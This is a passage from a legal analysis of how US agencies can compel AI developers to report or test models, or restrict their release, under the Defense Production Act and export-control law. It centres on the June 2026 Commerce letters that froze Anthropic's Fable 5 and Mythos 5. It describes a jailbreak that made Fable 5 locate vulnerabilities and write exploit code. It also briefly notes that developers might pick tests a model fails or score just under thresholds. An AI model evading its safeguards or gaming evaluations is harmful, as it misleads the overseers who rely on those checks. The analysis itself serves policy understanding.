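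BIS asked the C-17's suppliers how well they protected themselves, so the comparison works well for questions about whether a foreign government could steal an AI model. It works less well for a survey of dangerous capabilities, which would cover how much harm the model could do to other people's computers in the wrong hands.

The government has a better argument for cyber capability. The ability to find weaknesses in a network is useful to the military, and the NSA has reportedly tried a version of Mythos for that purpose. Asking a developer how well its model finds vulnerabilities is therefore a direct question about what American industry can contribute to national defense, much like asking an aircraft maker how far its plane can fly. BIS would find this argument harder to make for a survey about biased or offensive answers.

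Congress also wrote in the Act's statement of policy that the government should use the Act to reduce the country's vulnerability to terrorist attacks. A policy statement does not itself create a power, but a judge could consider it when deciding what "administration of this Act" includes.

A more serious problem is that the 2023 order called for reports indefinitely, while past surveys covered an industry at a single point in time. BIS last assessed the American AI sector in 1994. The Institute's reading is generally favorable, but it acknowledges that indefinite reporting departs from past practice and could raise concerns about executive overreach. It notes that President George H.W. Bush, on signing a renewal of the Act in 1992, objected to using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data from American companies. Bush's comment does not bind a court, and the text seems to allow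 repeated reporting, since it covers "reports" and "the keeping of such records". But a judge who thought the government was using a survey power to build a permanent regulatory system would have some history to cite. The judge might also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts look for clear authorization from Congress before they accept a sweeping new use of an old statute.

Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues more broadly in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy, helped by an ever-expanding definition of national defense. This is a strong argument for Congress to narrow the Act, but it is less useful to a developer in court because Congress itself did much of the expanding when it rewrote the definition.

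Ball and Frazier's doubts about compulsory review are compatible with the Institute's reading, because a duty to answer questions is much narrower than a review or licensing system. Section 705 supports such a duty fairly well.

### Existing results or new tests?

A report's value depends on the tests behind it, so it matters whether BIS could also require developers to run new ones. Neither the 2023 order nor the BIS proposal clearly required new tests. Both called for the results of red-team testing, and the order's interim instructions covered only tests the company had already conducted.

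The government's best textual argument is that section 705 lets it require "reports" as well as documents that already exist. Companies that answer industrial surveys routinely calculate figures they have never written down, such as how long it would take to double production. On this view, measuring how often a model can break into a simulated network is the same kind of calculation, though more expensive.

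A developer would reply that describing its business is different from conducting an experiment that the government designed. A serious cyber evaluation takes specialist staff, computing time and a purpose-built network. The Toxic Substances Control Act expressly lets the Environmental Protection Agency require chemical manufacturers to test their products, but Section 705 has no comparable language.

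The developer probably has the stronger argument, at least if the test would be large or unlike anything the company normally does. BIS would have a better case if it asked for a new analysis of data the company already had, such as a breakdown of failed and successful attempts.

Alternatively, government staff could run the test themselves. The president may inspect the "books, records, and other writings, premises or property" of any person. A model is a developer's property, and an official might argue that inspecting software means running it, just as a factory inspector might reasonably ask to see a machine switched on. But Congress listed property alongside books and records, which suggests an examination of what is already there. Spending two weeks trying to make a model attack a network, with its safeguards off, goes well beyond that. No court appears to have decided the issue, and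 a warrantless inspection would also raise constitutional questions.

Section 705 also says a company does not have to bring its original records to the government if it supplies a certified copy or agrees with the government on what the records contain. This makes sense for ledgers, but a copy of a model's weights is what a developer would least want to hand over. If officials did win the right to test a model, both sides would probably prefer to test it on the developer's own machines.

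BIS could learn a lot without settling these questions. Leading developers already test their models for cyber capability. BIS could demand the full results, including failed runs, the time each attack took, and whether the safeguards were on. It could also tell developers to keep the logs so that officials could check them later. The results would not be independent, however, because developers choose their own tests. A company that wants to launch soon has a reason to choose tests that its model will fail, since failing makes the model look less dangerous.

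### What a priority order can compel

Title I is a stronger power because it lets the president make a company supply something. Under section 101 of the Act, 50 U.S.C. 4511, the president can require a company to accept a contract that promotes the national defense, if the company is capable of performing it, and to perform that contract before any other. Willful refusal carries the same maximum penalties as under section 705.

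BIS implements this through a system that rates contracts either DO or DX. DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over unrated orders. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the government could use this system to get priority access to an AI developer's ordinary service. If demand for a new model exceeded the available computing capacity, an agency with a rated order would be served before commercial customers. The government already uses priority orders for software and other information technology.

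Putting its order ahead of other customers' orders would help an agency test a model that is already on sale, but for pre-release testing the agency would be asking for something the developer doesn't yet sell. Current regulations let a company reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A developer could argue that an unreleased model is an item it does not supply.

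A developer's past cooperation might weaken this defense. Officials could argue that developers with CAISI agreements already provide early access as a service. That argument would be stronger if the developer had already given the model to trusted partners. But if helping CAISI voluntarily makes it easier for the government to compel help later, a cautious developer has a reason not to sign an agreement.

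The Institute for Law & AI notes that the right to reject such orders comes from the regulation rather than the Act itself, so the president could try to override it with an executive order. A court would then have to decide how far the Act's text reaches. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whose work both the Institute and Rozenshtein rely on, doubts that the Act clearly covers products a company does not ordinarily supply. He argues that Congress should have stated such a power plainly if it meant to grant it. Some federal agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), have read the Act more broadly.

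A successful order would give officials access to the model but would not stop the developer from releasing it. The government would also have to pay, because it would be placing an order.

### The Pentagon's threat in February 2026

The Pentagon made the most direct attempt to use Title I against an AI developer, in a dispute over contract terms rather than safety testing. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The wider dispute concerned the government's powers as a customer, but the legal analysis of the threat also applies to compulsory testing.

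Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes two demands the Pentagon might have made. It could have asked Anthropic for the same model without the contractual restrictions, or told the company to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks.

The government could argue that it wanted an existing product under different contract terms. Title I lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary or appropriate. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions were part of the service and that it offered nobody an unrestricted Claude. It could also cite the regulations, which let a company turn down a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI has observed that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein cites this observation but thinks the breadth of the allocation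 power arguably favors the government.

Section 707 also supports Anthropic's position. It forbids companies to impose different terms on rated orders than on other comparable orders, which protects the government from being treated worse than other customers. This suggests that Congress expected equal terms to be the norm, while the Pentagon wanted better ones.

Forced retraining would be much harder to justify, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The government could respond that the Act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item. Rozenshtein compares such a demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests, ruling that Congress had chosen not to grant the power. The government would have a stronger position under the DPA, because the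 FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general statute that fills gaps in court procedure. Forced retraining would also raise First Amendment questions about whether training a model is expression.

Cyber testers would face a similar problem because they want a model without its safeguards. Some safeguards are separate filters that a developer can switch off, and a demand to do so resembles the Pentagon's demand for different terms. Others are trained into the model. If the developer already keeps an internal version without them, the government could describe that version as an existing product that the company doesn't sell. Otherwise, the order would require the developer to make one, and Baker's objection would fully apply.

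Rozenshtein expected that a company faced with a formal order would comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and within days ask a court to block the order. But he observed that Hegseth did not need to win in court. A credible threat might be enough to change a company's behavior, particularly when it is hard to predict how a judge would rule. A threat could work the same way for an official who wants early access to a model, which is another reason to be careful about calling the existing testing arrangements voluntary.

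The threat also contrasted awkwardly with Republicans' earlier complaint that President Biden's 2023 reporting requirement under the Act was overreach. Title I is far more coercive than a reporting requirement, and a Republican administration was now proposing to use it against a company over the terms of a contract.

### Could Title I delay a release?

Within Title I, a president who wanted to keep a dangerous model off the market would most likely use the allocation power. The Institute for Law & AI describes two ways to turn it into a rough licensing system. The government could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its safety conditions, or it could order companies that didn't meet them to prioritize other work over frontier models.

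The Institute considers this unlikely and says it would be a more aggressive use of the Act than any before. FEMA used the Act's allocation power in April 2020 to keep scarce masks and gloves from leaving the country, so the Institute goes too far in reporting that no administration had used that power since the Cold War. But the pandemic is still a poor precedent for holding back a model, because officials were dealing with a physical shortage and wanted more masks in American hospitals.

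Section 101 also requires two findings before the president can use it to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs can't be met another way without significantly disrupting the civilian market. The Act defines "materials" to include products and technical information, so a model might count as one. But it would be odd to call a model scarce when the developer can copy it at almost no cost and the government's objection is that too many people are about to get it. The chips that run the model are scarce, so an order about chips would have a better chance in court, although judges would still ask whether the government was really managing a shortage.

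### The December 11 expiry date

All of these powers are temporary. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically, and lately it has done so for a few months at a time. The Act was due to expire on September 30, 2025, but Congress did not extend it until November, and then only to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The report's February 2026 update records a further extension to September 30, 2026, in the annual defense bill.

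A stopgap spending law moved the DPA's expiration date from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed it on September 2 (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). As of November 30, Congress had not passed another stopgap (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Lawmakers were discussing one that would run until February or March. It could extend the DPA again, as the last one did, but funding the government does not automatically extend the DPA.

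A lapse would end the president's power to issue new Title I orders, but its effect on section 705 is less clear. That section lets the president collect information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", yet the expiry clause covers section 705 along with most of Title VII. Courts usually try to give every part of a statute some effect, so a judge might let the government keep investigating compliance with earlier orders. A new survey of AI developers would be harder to defend, because BIS would have to explain how the survey helped to administer an Act that had mostly expired. Section 708, which covers voluntary agreements among companies, and the shield from damages in section 707 do not expire.

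Congress is considering a longer-term renewal. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill, H.R. 7688, by 41 votes to 0 and reported it on April 15, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Most of its changes to Title I would make the Act harder to use against a developer. The House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would delete the words "or appropriate" from the main power in section 101, so a president would have to find that a priority order was necessary for national defense. An order for early access to a model might no longer qualify if officials would merely find that access useful.

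The bill would also allow controls on the civilian market only during a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The controls could last a year, with one extension of up to 180 days. A president could therefore use the allocation power to hold back a model only temporarily, and would need an emergency declaration to do so.

Two of its changes would help the government. The maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order would rise from $10,000 to $100,000, though that is still trivial for a leading developer. More importantly, agencies could waive or revise regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. If AI models counted as a critical technology, officials might use this power to set aside the rule that lets companies reject orders for things they don't supply.

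The bill would also broaden some powers to collect information. According to the Congressional Research Service, the changes would give more officials access to information such as federal agencies' own plans for using the Act. That falls far short of requiring reports on frontier models. In June, an amendment with matching language reached the House Rules Committee (2026), apparently for the annual defense bill. As the September deadline approached, Congress postponed it by ten weeks without changing the powers.

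## Can export controls restrict a model until it is tested?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two frontier models within hours. No other use of existing powers has come as close to recalling an AI product. In principle, the department could use the same kind of license requirement to hold a model back until the government had tested it. But export controls don't apply to a release limited to Americans, and their legal basis is doubtful when customers use a model over the internet, as most do. The legal basis is stronger when a developer sends a model's files abroad or lets foreign employees work with them.

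The power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Unlike the DPA, it has no expiration date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. It mainly covers dual-use products, which are civilian products that also have military, terrorist or law-enforcement uses. BIS implements it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which specify what needs a license, and for which countries and customers.

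### What counts as an export

ECRA covers "items", which the U.S. Code (2021) defines as commodities, software or technology. Technology includes information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". A chip is a commodity, and the instructions for making it are technology, even if an engineer only explains them aloud.

Sending an item out of the country is an export, whether it goes by ship or by email. ECRA also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. If an engineer in California shows a controlled design to a colleague from India who is on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. The term "foreign person" includes foreign companies and governments but excludes U.S. citizens, green-card holders and some protected groups, such as refugees.

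Licenses can also cover a reexport, which is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an "in-country transfer", which is a change in who uses an item, or for what, within a single foreign country. Despite the name, an in-country transfer does not include a sale from one American to another in the United States.

### Control lists and is-informed letters

BIS normally publishes a list of controlled items, each with a classification number. It can also require a license for an unlisted item because of who will use it or how. The fastest way to do this is an is-informed letter, which tells one company that certain exports now need a license. The requirement applies at once. ECRA expressly provides for such individual notices.

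BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Those letters concerned particular customers.

ECRA's penalties are much heavier than the DPA's. A person who willfully violates ECRA faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Civil penalties can reach $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Commerce Department can also bar a violator from exporting controlled items, which would be a serious penalty for a developer with customers around the world.

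### The June 12 letter to Anthropic

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It offered Fable 5 to the public, with strong safeguards against use for hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive work. The government had already tested Fable 5. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that Commerce Department agencies had approved it for launch days earlier, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

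Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of writing prompts that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon took its findings to Anthropic first. On Friday, June 12, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the issue with federal officials.

At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either model, as News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reported from a copy Bloomberg had seen. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. A person close to the company said Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

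Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not cover.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The administration said that the threat was serious and that Anthropic was unwilling to address it. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. An official told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened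 its own defenses, perhaps within weeks.

Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique exposed only routine defensive work. When the company tested other models on the same tasks, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit.

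These comparisons suggest that Amazon's examples were not alarming in themselves, but someone else might have been able to use the technique to get more out of Fable 5. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes the best case for the government's concern: Anthropic had itself decided that Mythos 5 was too dangerous for general release, so an easy way around Fable 5's safeguards could have given anyone much the same abilities. But the government has published no test showing that the jailbreak did this. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the safeguards in place before and after the episode and considered both sets extraordinarily strong.

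The shutdown also harmed security. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, because it kept allied governments from using the models for cyber defense. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

### How the control ended

On June 26, a second letter from Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to organizations listed in an annex and to foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged, so for four days some customers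 could use Mythos 5 while nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

The department lifted the control on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests.

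Anthropic also promised more pre-release testing just after the government had shut down its products. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to work with the government's testers. It will report serious jailbreaks to officials and set aside computing power for government testing and research. The company presented these commitments as extensions of its existing cooperation, and no published license makes them binding.

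### The emerging-technology power

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One was section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which covers "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before.

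The section lets the Commerce secretary impose interim controls on such technologies, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", so Congress clearly had is-informed letters in mind. But the section allows them only for technology that the government has "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, as the U.S. Code prints it, the president must lead a process involving the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. They must consider whether other countries are developing the technology and how controls would affect its development in the United States. The process must also include a public notice and comment period.

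Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 whether the department had gone through that process and, if not, why it didn't have to. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked what standard the department had applied and whether other developers' models had the same capability.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications but don't have to approve an is-informed letter. That may well be true of is-informed letters in general, but it doesn't explain how these two models came to be identified as an emerging technology, which section 4817 requires before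 BIS sends a letter under it.

Commerce could argue that interim controls would be useless if officials had to wait for public comments while a dangerous model spread. That is a good reason for Congress to create an emergency exception, but the section doesn't contain one. A court would probably reject this ground unless Commerce can point to an earlier process that covered frontier models.

### The military-intelligence rule

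The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It lets BIS require a license for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that they will end up supporting military intelligence in China, Russia, Venezuela or several other listed countries. BIS doesn't have to identify an emerging technology first, so the missing interagency process matters less here.

The rule covers diversion to either a "military-intelligence end use" or a "military-intelligence end user". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines the end use narrowly, as developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items in support of an intelligence organization. Breaking into a hospital's network with ordinary software might not qualify as such a use.

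The end-user branch fits better. It names Russia's GRU and the intelligence bureau of China's Joint Staff Department, among others, and covers them wherever they operate. Officials could reasonably fear that such an agency would use a model that finds software vulnerabilities. Mayer Brown agrees that this concern has a factual basis in the public record.

That fear doesn't obviously justify blocking a nurse in Canada or an Anthropic researcher from France. The government's best answer is that a Russian officer can pose as a Canadian customer, so a ban limited to Russia would accomplish little. But BIS must find an unacceptable risk for "specific exports", and Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on this basis unprecedented. A court might accept a broad restriction for a few days while officials investigated a new jailbreak, but it would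 probably want better evidence for a longer one.

BIS reviews license applications under this rule with a presumption of denial. That makes the rule an awkward starting point for a testing program, because a developer that passed every test would still face that presumption. In June, the department avoided the problem by exempting customers from the license requirement instead of issuing them licenses.

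Both grounds also require an export. Whether there is one depends on what the government is trying to control: the model's weights, its answers, or the use of the model itself.

### Control of weights

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a model's weights as the clearest fit for export controls. Anyone with enough computing power can run the model from its weights, so exporting them is much like exporting a copy of a valuable program.

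The government tried to restrict models through export controls in January 2025, when BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule at the end of the Biden administration. The rule extended controls on advanced chips and added controls on the weights of some models. Before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). More than a year later, Holland & Knight (2026) still described the government's position as a policy of non-enforcement. If the rule's text is still in force, a later administration might be able to revive the control on weights without writing a new one.

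A control on weights would do little to restrict ordinary customers' use of a model like Fable 5, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. It would affect a developer that wanted to run the model in foreign data centers. It would also affect foreign employees who handle the weights in the United States, since giving them access could be a deemed export.

This second effect could give the government some influence over models that a developer keeps for its own use, which the voluntary framework does not cover. If BIS controlled the weights of models above some level of cyber capability, a developer might need a license before its foreign researchers could work on one, even if it never planned to release the model. But Rozenshtein warns that restricting these researchers could exclude some of the people needed to fix the model and, over time, make it harder for American companies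 to recruit foreign talent.

A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download would have a different defense, because section 734.7 of the EAR generally excludes software that is widely available to the public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic might use this exception too. That argument seems harder to make, because Anthropic offered the public a service without releasing the software.

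### Control of outputs

The government might instead treat a model's answers as exports. Suppose a model answers a user in another country with working code to break into a controlled industrial system. The answer crosses the border, and it might count as technology if it contains information needed to develop or use an item the EAR covers, such as software for cyberattacks.

Rozenshtein thinks this reading is arguable. It doesn't depend on whether the user receives the model, because the user plainly receives the answer. It also matches the danger more closely than a control on weights does, since an attacker needs the exploit, wherever the model runs.

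But most answers contain nothing of the kind. A control on outputs would require a developer to block particular kinds of help, which Fable 5's safeguards were already meant to do. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that those safeguards failed often enough to make blocking every user necessary. The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the safeguards failed that often.

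Lutnick's letter instead required a license for the models themselves and did not name any controlled items that their answers could help someone make or use. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that answers no one has requested yet are at most potential exports, and BIS has maintained that potential access to technology is not a release.

### Is remote use an export?

The June letter therefore depends mainly on treating access to a running model as an export. BIS had taken nearly the opposite position on cloud services for 17 years.

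In an advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that letting customers run programs on a provider's remote computers is a service outside the EAR, because the provider doesn't send the customer any commodity, software or technology. The provider therefore didn't have to ask about customers' nationality. An export could still occur if the provider sent controlled software or instructions.

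In a second opinion, issued in January 2011, BIS concluded that cloud providers were not "deemed exporters" even if foreign staff who managed their systems could see customers' controlled technology, according to Nixon Peabody (2011). The opinion helps cloud companies more than AI developers, whose employees may work directly with the weights.

The third opinion is the closest to the Anthropic case. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered customers who used an application on a remote server without downloading it. The foreign user sent data to the server and got processed data back, much as a person does when typing a question into Fable 5. BIS found no export of software and thus no basis for a license requirement, even if the user was a foreign government.

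The government could find some support in one sentence of that opinion, where BIS noted that there "may be export of technology in this context". A conventional online program usually processes information the customer already has, while a frontier model can supply information the customer lacks. This difference supports controlling particular answers better than it supports controlling all access to the model.

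Advisory opinions also have limited legal weight. BIS bases each one on the facts in a particular request, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) cautioned that the 2009 opinion expressed only BIS's views. BIS could change its view, but it would be in a stronger position if it first announced the change and explained why using a model differs from using other remote software. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the agency's website in June, while Anthropic had to comply with a letter based on the opposite view.

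The government's other main argument concerns distillation, in which someone trains a new model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese companies do this to its models. If a foreign laboratory can extract much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions, access might amount to a slow release of the model. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing the model to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A specialist can sometimes work backward from object code to the source code, yet the EAR doesn't treat giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export.

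The comparison works well for foreign users in the United States but less well for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export. Even so, users abroad get neither the object code nor the weights. The government would have a better argument against a particular laboratory that had sent millions of suspicious requests than against everyone who could send one.

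In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would fill the gap by giving BIS authority over remote access to items under the EAR. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that BIS needs new authority, and Rozenshtein reads it similarly. The bill is weak evidence of what the 2018 law means, because only one chamber has passed it and lawmakers sometimes clarify powers that an agency already has. But together with the three opinions, it makes the government's reading harder to defend. If enacted, the bill would remove much of the difficulty for a model that was itself subject to the EAR.

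The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could avoid the question in narrower cases, because ECRA also lets the government restrict what Americans do to support foreign military intelligence services, even if nothing leaves the country. Its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) put that power into effect. BIS could probably use the power to forbid a developer from serving Russia's GRU, but it would be a poor basis for blocking everyone else's access.

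### The November rule on remote use of chips

BIS took a more conventional approach to remote access. Chinese AI laboratories had been using advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without having to import them. An interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

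The rule shows how BIS can restrict a service by controlling the equipment used to provide it. The chip is an item under the EAR, and whether it needs a license depends partly on who will use it remotely. BIS therefore doesn't have to claim that a Chinese company "receives" a chip whenever it rents time on one.

BIS could apply the same method to weights. If a developer wanted to send a model to a data center in Singapore, BIS could require a license and restrict who used the model there. But the method doesn't cover a model running in Virginia, because the developer hasn't exported the weights. If anything, the rule makes the June letter look more unusual. The government could reply that renting out computing power is different from supplying a model that can write exploits, but BIS hasn't published a rule that makes this distinction.

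### How a license could require testing

ECRA doesn't mention testing AI models, but it lets the Commerce Department attach conditions to licenses. BIS could require a license to export the weights of a powerful model and grant one only after CAISI had tested the model. It could also require the developer to fix serious problems, test again after major updates, or keep the model from certain users.

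The Bureau of Industry and Security already requires outside testing under some chip export licenses. Under its January 2026 rule on exports to China, a qualified independent laboratory must check every shipment of certain advanced chips before it leaves the United States. The laboratory only confirms that the chips have the capabilities the exporter described. A cyber evaluation would take longer and involve more judgment, but the rule is a useful precedent for making a company pay for an independent test before it can export.

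A testing condition would also have to serve ECRA's purposes, which include preventing the use of exports to disrupt critical infrastructure and denying other countries items that would add significantly to their military potential. Controls on models with cyber capabilities fit these purposes well. But Congress also told the government to use controls only as far as necessary and warned that they are less effective when foreign suppliers offer the same items. The case for restricting an American model is therefore weaker if Kimi K2.7 has the same capabilities that worry officials.

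If a developer wanted to run a new model in data centers in Ireland and Japan, BIS could tell it not to send the weights there until CAISI had spent three weeks testing the model with its safeguards off. A developer that needed those data centers would have a strong reason to cooperate. But one with enough computers in the United States could serve European and Japanese customers from there, and BIS would have to rely on the disputed claim that those customers' access was an export.

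Congress also stated that BIS should generally decide license applications within 30 days, the same as the maximum review period in Executive Order 14409. For license applications, however, 30 days is only a goal, so a developer could wait much longer.

BIS might get test results without requiring a license. ECRA allows the Commerce Department to "require and obtain such information" as it needs to carry out the law. BIS could ask a developer how well a model finds vulnerabilities in order to decide whether to control the weights. Unlike a DPA survey, this demand wouldn't depend on a statute that Congress has to renew every few months. ECRA generally keeps licensing information from the public but lets officials share it with other agencies case by case, so they could pass a warning to CISA. But a request that had little to do with exports would be vulnerable in court, and the power to obtain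 information doesn't clearly include running new tests.

The threat of another letter may matter more than any written condition. Asked at the July hearing how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The remark makes it harder to regard the June order's framework as purely voluntary. It also gives developers little guidance. They need some assurance that passing a test makes a restriction less likely, but the Commerce Department had reportedly tested and approved Fable 5 before restricting it.

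### What a published classification would change

BIS could give developers clearer notice by classifying frontier models publicly. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category for items that BIS wants to control before it settles on a permanent entry. In January 2020, BIS used the software version of this category, 0D521, to control a program that trained neural networks to find objects in satellite images.

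A classification could apply to any model that met a stated technical threshold, whoever made it. Developers would know before a launch that they needed a license and could plan for testing. They could also argue about whether their model met the threshold, which is hard when the standard is secret. OpenAI would no longer be free to sell a model with abilities much like those that led BIS to restrict Anthropic's, or BIS would at least have to explain why it treated the two models differently.

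Choosing the threshold would be as hard as for a DPA reporting rule, because computing power is a poor guide to cyber capability and the NSA's benchmark is classified. If BIS published a simpler test, some developers might learn to score just below the threshold.

Classifying a model would also not solve the access problem. It would establish that the model is a controlled item, which was only an assumption in the June letter, but not that a customer who asks the model a question has received that item.

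Kessler told the July hearing that he expected more rules on frontier model releases. But when a Republican member asked about rulemaking, he said he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

### Releases limited to Americans

Even a perfectly drafted export control would not cover a model offered only to citizens, green-card holders and American companies in the United States, provided the companies' foreign employees don't use it. ECRA covers exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, along with some activities of Americans that support foreign weapons programs or military intelligence. BIS therefore could not require a license for the domestic offering, even though an American criminal could use the model against an American hospital.

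This gap made no practical difference in June, because Anthropic couldn't separate its foreign users from its American ones. A developer with more warning might be able to. It could check customers' identities, as banks already do, before giving them access to its most capable model, but it would lose foreign revenue and many American users who didn't want to hand over a passport. If BIS controlled the weights, the developer would also have to keep the model from its own foreign staff. Export controls therefore give the government a lot of influence over a global launch but little over a carefully restricted domestic one.

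### Can anyone challenge a letter?

A developer would find an is-informed letter harder to challenge than most agency actions. Section 4821 of ECRA exempts most actions under the law from the APA's main rulemaking and judicial-review provisions. BIS therefore usually doesn't have to seek comments before it acts, and a company can't bring the ordinary APA claim that a decision was arbitrary. Civil penalties are an exception, since the department can impose them only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

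A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the power Congress gave them. The APA exemption also doesn't cancel requirements in ECRA itself, such as the separate notice and comment period in Section 4817.

Anthropic didn't sue over the June letter, but one of its customers did. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company with employees in Canada, filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in federal court in Washington. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its product. It asked the court to vacate the order and block its enforcement, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority under both ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

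Legion also argued that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has largely exempted from IEEPA. The *Harvard Law Review* essay describes this exemption as a limit that the EAR lacks. That seems mistaken, because ECRA incorporates IEEPA's exemptions in both its general provisions and section 4817. If a court accepted Legion's argument, the government would have trouble under either law.

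No court appears to have ruled on these claims. The government lifted the control a week after Legion sued, which gave it a strong argument that the case was moot, meaning the court had nothing left to decide. Legion could respond that a defendant shouldn't escape judgment by stopping a practice it is free to resume, and quote Kessler's remark about the tools at BIS's disposal. Legion would still have to persuade a judge that another letter was likely enough to affect its business.

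## Do emergency economic powers reach AI developers?

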